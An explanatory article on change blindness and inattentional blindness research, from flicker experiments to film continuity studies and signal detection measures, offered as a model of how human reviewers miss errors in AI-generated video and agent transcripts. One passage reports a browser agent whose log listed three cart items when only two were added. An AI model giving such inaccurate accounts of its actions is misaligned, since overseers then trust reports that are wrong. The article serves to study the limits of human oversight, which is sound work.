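# Change blindness as a model of how human overseers miss errors in long AI outputs

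## What are change blindness and inattentional blindness?

Change blindness is the failure to notice a difference between an earlier and a later view of a scene, even though each view is plainly visible. Film audiences miss most continuity errors, which are details that differ between two shots when they should have stayed the same. The psychologists Simons and Levin give two examples in *Change blindness* (1997). In *Ace Ventura: When Nature Calls*, a chess board has its pieces in one shot and is empty in the next. In *Goodfellas*, a child plays with blocks that come and go between shots. Simons and Levin explain that nearly every film has such errors because crews shoot scenes out of order and often film parts of one scene on different occasions.

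AI-generated video contains errors of the same kind. One clip from Seedance, ByteDance's text-to-video model, shows a baby kangaroo hopping out of its mother's pouch. The pouch looks like fabric, and it disappears as the baby runs away. Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2025) use the clip as the lead example in *Spotlight*. They collected 600 generated videos and paid people to mark the errors, 1,604 in all. A viewer who knows roughly what a kangaroo looks like can spot the fabric in a single frame, but must remember earlier frames to notice that the pouch has disappeared, because a kangaroo with no visible pouch looks normal.

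Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice an unexpected thing in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known experiment, people counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. Jensen, Yao and colleagues (2011), in *Change blindness and inattentional blindness*, class both phenomena as failures of visual awareness. In both, the missed thing is easy to see once somebody points it out.

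Change blindness differs from inattentional blindness because noticing a change requires memory and comparison, while noticing that something is present requires neither. Rensink (2000), in *When Good Observers Go Bad*, breaks the perception of a change into a sequence of steps. The observer takes an item into visual short-term memory, holds it there across the interruption, and compares it with what is now in view. If nothing differs, the observer clears the memory and moves attention to another item. If any of these steps fails, the observer misses the change.

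Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something that is present, while change blindness is failing to notice a transition. A thought experiment adapted from Rensink (2009), in *Attention*, illustrates the difference. Two pictures alternate on a screen, each shown for half of the viewing time. Swapping them five times a second instead of once increases the number of changes but not the total time each picture is present.

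### Who reviews AI output, and what they look at

People still do much of the checking of AI systems. A study of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), found that 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. An AI agent here is a system that plans a task and carries it out with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The people who review the output of agents and video models work in quite different ways.

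Chinchure and colleagues paid annotators to mark errors in generated videos. The annotators earned $1.10 per task, or about $13 an hour, which implies roughly five minutes for each clip. For every error, they gave a start and end time, a category, a written description and a rating from 1 to 5 of how noticeable it was. The clips lasted 6.5 seconds on average, so this work is closer to inspecting one shot than to watching a film.

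Many users of agents look only at the finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI about occasions when they had accepted output without evaluating it carefully. One described asking an agent to build something, trying a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Another started paying attention only after finding that an AI had cited an article that did not exist. Because the interviewers asked about lapses, the answers illustrate how people skip checking but not how often they do. Participants checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short or when the system had done well before.

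Software developers who use AI agents can read a transcript, or trace, which is the step-by-step record of what an agent planned, did and saw. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they rarely watched an agent at work. When they opened its action log or written reasoning, they skimmed. They did most of their checking afterwards, on the code the agent had produced, and at least one of them read that code line by line for serious projects. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were practised users, so less experienced people may well check differently.

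Reading the transcript matters because finished work can hide how it was produced. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch agents' errors, some of which are costly or irreversible.

### Why these outputs resemble film

A film, a long generated video and an agent transcript all contain more details than anyone can keep in mind, and people follow them for the story. According to Simons and Levin, a viewer carries the gist of a scene from one view to the next, meaning its general sense without most of the details, and assumes the details are the same as long as the gist is. The gist of a transcript is that the agent had a goal, made a plan, met some obstacles and reported a result.

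There is some evidence that reviewers rely on that account. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process. Many participants also wanted to leave the agent running, do something else and come back to review. A reviewer who does this has to connect what is on the screen now with what happened earlier, which they may not have seen.

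One episode from the same research fits the comparison with film less well. A participant using the agent to order a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant read the log and believed it, although the interface displays the log and the browser side by side and comparing them would have exposed the error. In a 2009 article, Rensink distinguishes change, in which one thing is transformed over time, from difference, which a person finds by comparing two separate things, and cautions that the two tasks may not engage the same perceptual mechanisms. The mismatch here was a difference, since neither the log nor the browser had turned into the other. The episode also fits a simpler explanation, that the participant trusted the log and saw no reason to compare.

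Text also differs from film in that the reader of a transcript, unlike a viewer in a cinema, can go back to an earlier step at any time. The limit on memory therefore affects only readers who do not look again.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Comparing film viewers with reviewers of AI output requires a common measure of performance. The standard one comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell a faint signal from noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists medical diagnosis and factory inspection among the theory's uses. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

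Suppose a reviewer judges a series of items, such as video clips or steps in a transcript, and flags those that seem to contain an error. Flagging a faulty item is a hit, passing one is a miss, and flagging an error-free item is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of faulty items the reviewer flags, the miss rate is 1 − H, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of error-free items the reviewer flags.

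The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of an error. Faulty items give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two distributions overlap. The reviewer flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Two numbers then describe performance:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.50) is 0. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average evidence from faulty items and the average from sound ones. A reviewer with a d' of 0 cannot tell the two apart. The criterion measure, c, is 0 for a reviewer who has no bias toward or against flagging, positive for one who wants strong evidence before flagging anything, and negative for one who flags readily.

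A reviewer with a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate has a d' of about 1.81 and a c of about 0.38, since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28. The reviewer distinguishes errors from non-errors fairly well and is somewhat cautious about flagging errors. A colleague with a 70% hit rate and a 30% false-alarm rate has the same 30% miss rate, but a d' of only about 1.05 and a c of 0.

The miss rate alone doesn't distinguish these two people, who need different help. If the cautious reviewer lowers the criterion to c = 0, misses fall to about 18% and false alarms rise to about 18%. The colleague could also get misses down to 18% by flagging more, but false alarms on sound items would rise to about 44%. The colleague needs help seeing the errors, through training or a better display, more than encouragement to speak up.

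Factory quality-control inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in the inspectors' criterion rather than failing eyesight or attention, and that the remedies based on this finding would not work if sensitivity were falling.

The same ambiguity affects research on inattentional blindness, where experimenters usually ask people once, after the event, whether they noticed anything unusual. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, asked more than 25,000 people such questions. In some experiments they also asked people who had been shown nothing unusual, to measure the false-alarm rate. In their largest experiment, 71% of those who had been shown an extra object reported it, and about 7% of the others reported one that was not there. That gives a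 d' of 2.01 and a c of 0.45. The positive c indicates a bias toward answering no, so some of the people counted as blind in this literature may have seen something and hesitated to mention it. A reviewer who finds a step in a transcript slightly odd but doesn't report it would produce the same kind of miss.

The formulas make d' independent of caution only if the evidence for faulty and sound items follows normal curves of equal spread, which an experiment with only yes-or-no answers cannot test. They also require a count of sound items. Clips and steps can be counted directly, but an hour of continuous video must first be divided into segments. Using the formulas also requires knowing which errors were there to find. Chinchure and colleagues kept only annotators who had marked at least three errors per video for their second round, a rule that favours people who flag readily. A later check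 of 100 annotations found 93% of the written explanations correct, so false alarms were probably few, but the check could not reveal errors that every annotator had missed.

### Searching for errors and happening on them

Besides a reviewer's caution, it also matters whether they are looking for errors at all. Incidental detection is noticing a change without having been told to look for one, and intentional detection is noticing it while searching for changes. People can be much better at intentional detection. When Simons and Levin replaced the actor in a short film during a cut, 67% of viewers failed to notice, but viewers who knew to look for changes had little trouble.

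Knowing to look does not always help so much. Rensink (2000) points out that many changes to a picture stay hard to find even when observers expect a change and have practised finding one, if something such as a flicker masks the moment of change. Expecting a change probably helped more with the film because viewers had one central person to compare across one cut, while a photograph of a street or a room has dozens of objects, any of which might have changed. Inattentional blindness, by contrast, largely vanishes once people suspect that the extra item will matter. An instruction to watch for errors should therefore do more for a reviewer who would otherwise overlook an odd object than for one who must find two moments in a long sequence that disagree.

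Reviewers of AI output also differ in whether they search for errors. Paid annotators search from the start. A user who only glances at an agent's finished work will find an error only by chance. Developers fall in between because they do search, but often for particular things such as a failed test, so they may notice a contradiction between the twelfth step and the ninetieth only by chance.

The film examples raise the question of whether change blindness is a good model of the errors that reviewers of AI output miss, or only a vivid comparison. If it is a good model, the missed errors should be those that leave the gist intact and show only when someone compares two points in the transcript. Reviewers should also catch many more of these errors when a display puts the two points together. If they still miss the same errors with that display, or if they never opened the transcript, or noticed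 something odd and let it go, they missed the errors for another reason, which a better display will not fix.

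## Why do people fail to see large changes?

A visible change usually produces a transient, a brief flash or motion signal on the retina that draws the eye to the change. Experimenters cause change blindness by hiding this signal behind an eye movement or a blank screen, adding other signals that compete with it, or slowing the change until the signal is too weak to attract attention.

### Changes during an eye movement

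A person looking at a picture moves their eyes three or four times a second, in jumps called saccades. During each jump the image smears across the retina, and the smear hides the brief flicker that a change at that moment would otherwise produce. Grimes (1996) asked people to study photographs for a memory test and altered details during their saccades. The viewers knew that details might change and that they should report any changes they saw. According to Simons and Levin, they missed nearly 70% of the changes, and only half of them noticed when two people in a photograph exchanged heads. Their main task was to memorise the pictures, so people who only searched for changes might have done better.

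Readers can miss changes to the look of a text in the same way. Simons and Levin describe an experiment by McConkie and Zola (1979) in which people read text in alternating capital and small letters. During some saccades every letter switched case, and the readers almost never noticed. This suggests that readers keep little of a page's appearance from one glance to the next. It does not show that they would miss a changed word, because the words stayed the same.

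### The flicker method

Grimes's viewers might have missed the changes because the brain suppresses vision while the eyes are moving. *To See or Not to See* (Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, 1997) showed that change blindness does not depend on eye movements. In its flicker method, a photograph appears twice, and then an altered version appears twice. Each image appears for 240 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for 80 milliseconds. The cycle repeats until the viewer presses a key or 60 seconds have passed. Viewers also have to describe the change, which keeps them from guessing.

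In each of Rensink and colleagues' flicker experiments, ten people searched 48 photographs for changes. The changes were large. A prominent object might vanish and return, turn from blue to red, or shift its position. Even so, Simons (2000) notes in *Current Approaches to Change Blindness* that viewers rarely find a change in the first cycle of a flicker task. Changes to minor parts of the scene took Rensink and colleagues' viewers 10.9 seconds on average, or about 17 alternations between the two versions, and some pictures took about 50 seconds. When the experimenters removed the blanks between the versions, leaving the transient visible, the average fell to 0.9 seconds.

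Viewers were hardly any faster at finding changes when Rensink and colleagues showed each version of the photograph for 560 milliseconds without a break, instead of 240, so too little time to take in the picture was not the cause. Poor visibility was not the cause either, because viewers found the change much sooner when a word on the screen beforehand named the thing that would change. A word that named some other part of the scene did not help.

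### Mud splashes and gradual changes

A blank screen covers the whole picture, so it might cause change blindness by erasing the viewer's impression of the spot that changes. To test this, O'Regan, Rensink and Clark (1999) kept the picture on the screen and flashed patterns of dots onto it at the moment of the change. The dots did not cover the change, and a viewer who knew where to look could see it happen. Other viewers still had trouble finding it, although they needed fewer alternations than with a blank. *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) concludes that a signal elsewhere can cause change blindness simply by drawing attention away.

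Simons and colleagues then removed the distraction too. One photograph dissolved into another over 12 seconds, so that an object faded in or out or changed colour while everything else stayed the same. Viewers searched for the change and clicked where they thought it had happened. Other groups saw the two pictures separated by a quarter-second blank, or saw one replace the other instantly. Another group saw only one picture of each pair and guessed what might change. The table shows the share of changes each group located.

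| Type of change | Instant swap | Blank between pictures | Gradual change | Guess from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 97% | 57% | 64% | 16% |
| Colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

For objects, the difference between the results after a blank and during a gradual change is small enough to be chance. For colours, viewers did worse when the change was gradual. Lucky clicks inflate all these figures. If viewers who saw no change guessed as well as the guessing group, then only about 14% of the gradual colour changes and 26% of those after a blank were detected. The area of the change was not reliably related to how often people found it.

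Gradual colour changes may have been harder to spot because a colour halfway between two others looks normal, while a half-faded object looks wrong in a photograph. Simons and colleagues also suspect that people search differently in the two conditions. Someone expecting a blank knows they will have to remember the picture, but someone watching a continuous picture may trust that any change will catch their eye and so not try to memorise it. One participant in a pilot study realised that she needed to memorise the picture. She studied it at the start, closed her eyes until the end, and then looked for colours that differed from her memory.

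In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) tested gradual changes on many more people, 923 in all. Each watched a 20-second cartoon in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds, while one to three other things changed within a second. Viewers knew to look for changes, but not what kind. They reported 12% of the slow changes and 44% of the quick ones.

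People can miss a slow change between colours that they can tell apart. When Frey and colleagues took three cartoons in which nobody had noticed a slow change from yellow to orange and made the same change happen quickly, viewers reported it nearly 80% of the time. Another group, who saw no quick changes that could have distracted them, still reported only 4 of 174 slow ones.

### Where attention goes

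Without a transient to guide them, people look for changes in the parts of a scene that interest them. Before the flicker experiments, Rensink and colleagues asked five other people to describe each photograph briefly. Anything that at least three of them mentioned counted as a central interest, and anything that none of them mentioned counted as a marginal one. Viewers found central changes in 4.7 seconds on average and marginal ones in 10.9 seconds, even though the marginal changes covered over 20% more area. For example, viewers took 2.6 seconds to find a helicopter that moved in one picture, but 10.4 seconds to find a railing behind some people that moved about as far in another.

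Rensink and colleagues explained this centre-of-interest effect by concluding that people see a change only while they are attending to the thing that changes. In a flickering picture, viewers have to check one item after another, and they reach the railing late. More striking colours or shapes in the central objects seem a less likely explanation, because those objects should then have kept their advantage when an accurate word told viewers what to look for. With that cue, the gap shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

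Expectations also affect what people check. Simons and Levin describe an experiment in which people studied scenes containing ordinary and out-of-place objects. In a later memory test, they were better at noticing changes to the out-of-place objects than to the ordinary ones.

Attention is necessary but not sufficient for noticing a change. Film viewers can miss it when a different person replaces the main actor, even though they are watching that actor. People also miss changes to things they are using. In an experiment by Ballard and colleagues (1995), which Simons and Levin summarise, participants used a mouse to copy a pattern of coloured blocks. During some eye movements, the experimenters changed the colour of a block in the pattern. Participants rarely noticed, although they needed the pattern for the task and kept looking back at it.

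### Four steps to noticing a change

A viewer who attends to the right object can still miss a change by failing at any of Rensink's steps, which are encoding the detail, keeping it and comparing it with the later view. The viewer can also fail at a fourth step, reporting the difference.

People often fail to encode a detail because they need only the gist. Simons and Levin sent an experimenter to ask pedestrians for directions. During the conversation, two people carried a door between them, and a second experimenter took the first one's place. The two differed in height, build, haircut, clothing and voice, but only half the pedestrians noticed. Those who noticed were students of about the experimenters' age, and the rest were older. Simons and Levin suspected that the older people had encoded only "a student asking for directions". They repeated the experiment on students, with the same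 two experimenters dressed as construction workers so that the students would be likely to treat them as members of another group. Fewer than half of the students noticed the switch.

People may lose a detail they have seen by the time the next view arrives. According to Simons and Rensink (2005), in *Change blindness: past, present, and future*, people have a very detailed visual memory, but it lasts only about half a second or until something new replaces it. The flicker experiments point to replacement, because the blank between pictures lasted just 80 milliseconds. If the first picture had survived in memory alongside the second, a viewer could have spotted a moved object by seeing it in two places at once. In *On the Failure to Detect Changes in Scenes Across Brief Interruptions*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark varied the initial preview and the type of interruption in four further experiments,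 and again concluded that the earliest visual representations are short-lived unless attention stabilises them.

People can also remember a detail without comparing it with the later view. *Change Blindness: Theory and Consequences* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) reviews experiments in which people missed a change to an object but later recognised the original in a memory test. In one experiment, people who had missed the change recognised both the old object and its replacement more often than chance, so they had some memory of each. But people can score above chance without a complete memory of every object, and recognising an object in a test is easier than noticing without help that it has gone.

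The evidence for failures at the reporting step is more disputed. In flicker tasks, some people say they sense a change before they can see what it is, which Rensink has called mindsight. In *Converging evidence for the detection of change without awareness*, Thornton and Fernandez-Duque (2002) argue that the visual system can register a change and let it influence behaviour without the person knowing. Mitroff, Simons and Franconeri examined such claims against strict criteria and, according to Simons and Ambinder, argued that ordinary conscious detection can explain the results. Mindsight may also have a simpler explanation. People differ in how sure they need to be before they report a change, so some may respond to a first suspicion while others wait until they are certain.

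### Is the earlier view lost, or never compared?

Researchers disagree about which of these failures matters most. Many assumed that the new view overwrites the old one, leaving nothing to compare except what the viewer had attended to. According to a more radical theory, people store no visual detail and instead look again whenever they need it. Simons and Ambinder point out that the strongest form of this theory cannot be right, because people do detect some changes and must have stored something to do so.

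Both theories imply that a person who misses a change has lost the detail that changed, or never had it. Simons describes a test of this idea in which an experimenter holding a basketball asked pedestrians for directions. While they talked, a group of students walked past and took the ball. Only three people mentioned the ball when asked whether anything unusual had happened or anything had changed. When the experimenter asked directly whether there had been a basketball, more than half said yes and could describe its odd colouring, which one person correctly remembered as red and white.

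A leading question might have persuaded some people to say yes, but they could not have learned the ball's colours from it. These pedestrians remembered the ball and could see that the experimenter no longer had it, so they had the information they needed to notice the change. Overwriting may have erased their visual image of the ball but left a description they had stored when they attended to it, though this doesn't explain why they failed to notice that the ball was gone. The pedestrians who did not recall a ball even when asked may never have encoded it or may have forgotten it.

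Simons also suggests that people may encode the first view but not the second, because they already know what the scene is about. Some early results support this. Among people who missed a change of actor in a film, about 70% chose the first actor's features when asked what they had seen. If the second view had overwritten the first, they would have remembered the second actor's features instead. People may also merge details from both views into one plausible memory, but Simons found no direct evidence of this in research on change blindness.

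No single explanation fits all the results. Simons suggests that overwriting may account for missed changes in simple displays, such as arrays of shapes, while relying on first impressions may matter more in meaningful scenes. Missing a change also does not prove that a person lacks a detailed memory of the earlier view. Simons and Rensink note that the memory might fade too soon, sit in a part of the visual system that the comparison process cannot reach, have the wrong format, or go unused. When they wrote in 2005, no experiment had ruled out all of these possibilities.

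### How much can people see away from the centre of gaze?

Rosenholtz (2020) argues in *Demystifying visual awareness* that researchers have blamed attention for failures that come partly from the limits of peripheral vision. People see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. Further out, vision is less sharp and neighbouring shapes run together, an effect called crowding. For example, a person may easily identify a single letter off to one side but not the same letter with others close around it. At any moment in a flicker experiment, the change is probably in the viewer's peripheral vision.

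Rosenholtz and colleagues tested the idea by sorting pairs of flicker pictures into easy, medium and hard, according to how long people took to find the change. They then showed viewers what each change was and had them keep their gaze at a set distance from it, view both versions, and judge which one a third picture matched. Viewers could tell the versions apart from 10 degrees away for some easy changes, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length, but had to look much closer to the hard ones. Since the viewers knew what and where the change was, they were presumably attending to it, and the difficulty came from where their eyes were pointing.

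This account can also explain some of the evidence for attention. A word naming the changing object guides viewers' eyes as well as their attention, and people tend to look at interesting objects early. The flicker results alone therefore cannot show how much of the delay comes from attention and how much from eye position.

Coarse peripheral vision cannot explain why people miss changes to things they are looking at directly. The pedestrians in the door experiment were face to face with the person who was replaced. Simons and Levin report a pilot study in which people had to detect changes in an array of five objects. Eye tracking showed that they typically looked at every object, which suggests that misses in such tasks do not come from failing to look.

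Frey and colleagues put a mark near the slowly changing area at the beginning and end of each cartoon and told people to look at it whenever it appeared. Fifty people watched five cartoons each, and only one person noticed a slow colour change, in one cartoon. This is not a typical miss rate, because the researchers had picked cartoons in which nobody had noticed the change before. They also did not track eye movements, but the result still makes it unlikely that people missed the changes only because they were looking elsewhere. Rosenholtz agrees that peripheral vision is only part of the explanation and proposes that the visual system is also limited in how complex a decision it can make at once.

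### When a reminder is enough

Whether a reminder helps depends on which step failed. If a person stored both views but didn't compare them, a question may be enough, as it was for the pedestrians who remembered the basketball. If they never encoded the detail, or have lost it, they need to see the earlier view again. A reviewer who skimmed past a file name early in an agent's transcript may have to reopen that part of the transcript.

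A second look can help even when a person saw nothing change. Simons and Rensink give the example of a building that gradually disappears from a photograph over 12 seconds. Many viewers miss the change as it happens, but work out that the building has gone when they see the original photograph again.

Questions can also mislead people. Simons cites research on eyewitnesses who, in memory, mixed what they had seen with details that someone suggested afterwards. Asking whether there was a basketball could make some people remember one that was never there, whereas showing them the earlier scene lets them check.

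People can fail to find a difference even when both views are available. In the flicker experiments, two versions of an image alternated every 640 milliseconds, and some viewers searched for most of a minute. Giving them a single word that named the right object cut much of that time.

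## How many continuity errors do film viewers miss, and do they know it?

Filmmakers relied on change blindness long before psychologists measured it. The Soviet director Lev Kuleshov wrote that convincing editing makes an audience overlook small defects, such as an actor's costume changing between shots. In a badly edited scene, he warned, "the blunder will leap to the eye". Edward Dmytryk, a Hollywood director and editor, wrote in a 1984 book on editing that viewers watching an actor's eyes will ignore a mismatched arm or hand "nine times out of ten". Simons and Levin, who quote both men, point out that Dmytryk predicted the centre-of-interest effect later found in the flicker experiments.

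Dmytryk's figure was a rule of thumb. Counting the errors that audiences report would not give a better estimate, because a single viewer who spots a mistake can publicise it and set many others looking. *Change Detection Blindness in Moving Visual Scenes*, by Coppola, DeMair and colleagues, reports that Dorothy's pigtails change length five times in one scene of *The Wizard of Oz*. The error is now well known, but we can't tell from that what share of viewers missed it. To measure that share, a researcher has to plant an error and question each viewer separately.

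### Errors in a filmed conversation

Levin and Simons, in *Failure to detect changes to attended objects in motion pictures* (1997), showed ten viewers a short film of two actors talking across a table. At the cuts between camera angles, the plates on the table went from red to white, one actor's bright scarf disappeared, and the actors' arms changed position. The film had nine such errors, so the ten viewers had 90 chances in total to notice one. Coppola and colleagues report that the viewers, who did not expect any changes, missed 89 of the 90 (99%). When they watched the film again and looked for changes, they found only 20 and missed the other 70 (78%).

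The improvement on the second viewing could be explained by the instruction to look for changes or by having already seen the film once. Coppola and colleagues' own experiment helps separate these causes. They made a two-minute film of three people chatting at a table, with ten changes to objects and one change of actor. Twenty adults watched it, half of whom knew to look for changes. On the first viewing, those who were looking found 22% of the object changes and the others found 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone then watched the film again while looking for changes, and both groups' totals rose to about half.

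The second viewing helped much more than the instruction did. People who already know what the actors will say can attend to the table and the walls. The experiment was small and rather informal, and one pair of viewers discussed the film while watching it, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the result suggests that some of the improvement in Levin and Simons's experiment came from seeing the film twice.

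Some errors were also much easier to find than others. After two viewings, all 20 people had noticed that a picture on the wall had turned upside down. On the first viewing, nobody noticed that a window shade had dropped, that a crushed cup had reappeared whole, or that a necklace and a watch had vanished. The picture was large, but it also looked wrong on its own. A bare neck, like the kangaroo without its pouch, looks normal to anyone who has forgotten the necklace.

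Viewers also reported changes that had not happened. One said the man in the middle had taken off his watch, although he never wore one. After the first viewing, 60% of those who had not known to look for changes made at least one false report, compared with 30% of those who had. Unprepared viewers who suddenly have to list changes may guess, and a few guesses will be right, so their detection rates may be slightly too high.

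### Replacing the only actor

Viewers might miss a change of plates because they never look at the plates, so in their second experiment Levin and Simons changed the actor everyone was watching. In one film, an actor sitting at a desk hears a telephone and gets up. The camera cuts to the hallway, where a different actor answers it. In another, an actor crosses an empty classroom and begins to sit down, and after the cut a different actor finishes sitting. The two actors wore different clothes. Levin and Simons placed each cut in the middle of a movement, as professional editors do.

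The 67% of viewers who missed the change could still describe the action accurately, and some could describe features of one or both actors. Another group was told to look for a swap and watched a series of films, half of which contained one. *Edit Blindness* (Smith and Henderson, 2008) reports that this group missed fewer than 5% of the swaps. So viewers could easily tell the actors apart, but most did not compare them unless they had a reason to.

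The 67% comes from only 40 people, so the true rate among similar viewers could be between 52% and 80%. The rate also depends on how much the two actors look alike. Simons and Levin suggest that everyone would notice if a skunk replaced the actor. But in the film by Coppola and colleagues, the replacement resembled the original actor and wore similar clothes, and none of the 20 viewers noticed the switch, even on the second viewing, when all of them were looking for changes.

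Film viewers can miss a change to the central object even without a cut. Simons describes a short film in which the camera pans away from a soda bottle on a table and pans back to show a box in its place. Every viewer missed the change. This finding matters more for AI-generated video than the actor swap does, because many generated clips are a single continuous shot in which things change while out of frame or behind something else.

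Some viewers who miss such changes still remember what they saw. *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects* reports three further experiments with changes to central objects in films. In almost all conditions, viewers who had failed to report the change later recognised the object that had changed at a rate better than chance.

### Swapping a person in mid-conversation

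Watching a film is passive, and people might pay closer attention to somebody they are dealing with in person. Simons and Levin tested this in the experiment where one experimenter replaced another behind a door that two people were carrying. Seven of the 15 pedestrians reported the change. When the experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, most complained that the people with the door had been rude.

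All seven who noticed were students. In the follow-up, the experimenters dressed as construction workers, and only 4 of 12 students reported the change. One who missed it said she had just seen a construction worker and had not taken in anything about the individual. This fits Simons and Levin's explanation that people often store only a category.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but weak. Seven out of seven students noticed the first time and four out of twelve the second, a difference that would arise by chance only about once in a hundred such experiments. But three more of the twelve said they had noticed the swap when the experimenter asked about it directly. Simons and Levin did not count these three because none of them could describe any difference between the two men. Counting them would raise the second figure to seven out of twelve, and chance could then plausibly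 explain the difference. The construction workers' hard hats also covered much of their hair, which had been one of the differences between them.

Some pedestrians who noticed the swap kept giving directions to the new person, so their behaviour was not a reliable sign of what they had seen. The experimenters would have counted them among those who missed it if they had not asked.

### How editing hides the joins

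Kuleshov thought that mistakes stay hidden only if the editing is good. Popular films now contain as many as two or three thousand cuts, and only about 10% of them mark a change of scene, according to *Sequences in popular cinema generate inconsistent event segmentation* (2019). Audiences are unaware of most cuts, even though each one replaces the whole picture at once and should be easy to see.

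Smith and Henderson measured how often people miss cuts even when looking only for them. Seven people watched five-minute excerpts from seven films, including *Blade Runner* and *Citizen Kane*, and pressed a button whenever they saw an edit. They missed 15.8% of all edits. Smith and Henderson then compared 117 cuts to similarly framed shots of people.

| Type of cut | What the viewer sees | Share missed |
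|---|---|---|
| Between scenes | The new shot belongs to another scene | 9.4% |
| Gaze match | One person looks off screen, then the person they are looking at appears | 10.9% |
| Within a scene | The same scene from a new viewpoint | 25.1% |
| Match on action | The same scene from a new viewpoint, with the cut just as a movement starts | 32.4% |

Smith and Henderson propose that viewers miss cuts within a scene because they are busy following the story, even though their only task was to detect cuts. A sudden movement also competes with the cut for attention, much as the mud splashes competed with changes to photographs. *Edit Blindness* therefore treats most missed cuts as a form of inattentional blindness. *An exploration of the editing cut as an articulator in film* (2025) summarises a broader theory that Smith developed from this work, in which a cut seems invisible when it coincides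 with something that would shift a viewer's attention anyway, such as a new speaker in a conversation or a glance to one side.

Gaze matches are hard for this theory to explain. They give viewers a strong cue to look elsewhere, yet viewers detected nearly 90% of them. Smith and Henderson suggest that the actor's glance shows viewers where to look in the next shot, which leaves them spare attention to notice the cut. They also suspect that viewers with no reason to look for cuts would not notice them.

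Editors had other explanations for the misses. One of them, Walter Murch, wondered whether viewers blink at predictable moments that would be the best places to cut, according to *Eyeblink rate watching classical Hollywood and post-classical MTV editing styles*. Smith and Henderson tracked their viewers' eyes and found that blinks could explain few of the misses. About 12% of the missed cuts within a scene came within a tenth of a second of a blink, compared with 3% of the detected ones, and other types of cut showed no such difference. Eye movements did not explain the misses either. Viewers' eyes were open and still during most of the missed matches on action.

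These results support Kuleshov indirectly. A viewer who does not notice a cut has no reason to compare the new shot with the old one. But Smith and Henderson planted no continuity errors, so their experiment cannot show whether viewers miss more errors at the cuts they fail to notice.

### Skips forward and jumps back

In *Spatiotemporal jump detection during continuous film viewing*, Upadhyayula and Henderson (2023) avoided cuts by using silent one-minute clips from *1917*, a war film that looks like one continuous shot. Three copies of each clip played at the same time, one on schedule and the others half a second and a full second ahead, with only one visible. Every few seconds, the computer switched to another copy while the viewer was making a large eye movement, so the film skipped forward or repeated a moment the viewer had already seen. Viewers knew to look for these jumps and pressed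 a button when they saw one.

The 30 viewers in the first experiment missed about 28% of the jumps. They detected 77% of the backward jumps and 67% of the forward ones. The gap was wider in a second experiment with jumps of one or two seconds, where 29 other viewers detected 89% of the backward jumps and 73% of the forward ones. Lengthening a forward jump from one second to two made almost no difference to how many people noticed it.

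Jumps back may be easier to notice because viewers remember having just seen the same moment. Upadhyayula and Henderson think that expectation also plays a part. Viewers anticipate how a movement will continue, so after a skip forward they see roughly what they expected, only sooner. The researchers tested this by measuring how closely the pattern of on-screen motion after each jump matched the pattern before it. When the two patterns were similar, viewers were less likely to notice a skip forward but more likely to notice a jump back. Neither memory nor expectation explains the result for jumps back by itself.

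The viewers' caution cannot explain the difference between the two directions, because they did not know which way the film would jump next. But it may explain many of the misses overall. When the computer ran the same procedure without changing the film, viewers pressed the button only 0.2% of the time. Combined with the 67% hit rate for forward skips, that gives a sensitivity of about 3.3 and a criterion, c, of about 1.2, meaning that viewers reported a jump only when they had strong evidence of one. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, they would have missed about 5% of forward skips and raised false alarms about 5% of the time. These figures are rough, because such a low false-alarm rate depends on the extreme end of the normal curve, but they suggest that viewers often sensed something and did not press the button.

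Another reason for caution is that the researchers excluded about 54% of the jumps in the second experiment, mostly because the eye tracker had recorded blinks as eye movements. However, the difference between forward and backward jumps appeared in both experiments, and they excluded only 28% of the jumps in the first.

### How far the miss rates generalise

In the experiments, miss rates for continuity errors ranged from under 5%, for people watching for a swapped actor, to 100%, for people who did not expect a bottle to turn into a box. The rate depends on what changes, what the viewer is doing, and how many other things might have changed instead.

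The clips also lasted from a few seconds to five minutes. In a whole film, a detail and its contradiction can be an hour apart, so viewers have more time to forget the detail but also more time to notice something odd. Most of the experiments tested one kind of error at a time, so they cannot show whether finding one error makes people more alert to others or makes them stop looking.

Another problem with experiments on incidental detection is that each person can take part only once, because anyone who has been asked whether something changed will expect changes from then on. This is why so many of the figures come from small groups of people who each gave a single answer.

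Many participants were students with no special knowledge of what they were watching. Coppola and colleagues cite a study in which experts on American football spotted changes to scenes from matches more accurately and efficiently than other people. Professional reviewers who know their material may therefore miss less than these experiments imply.

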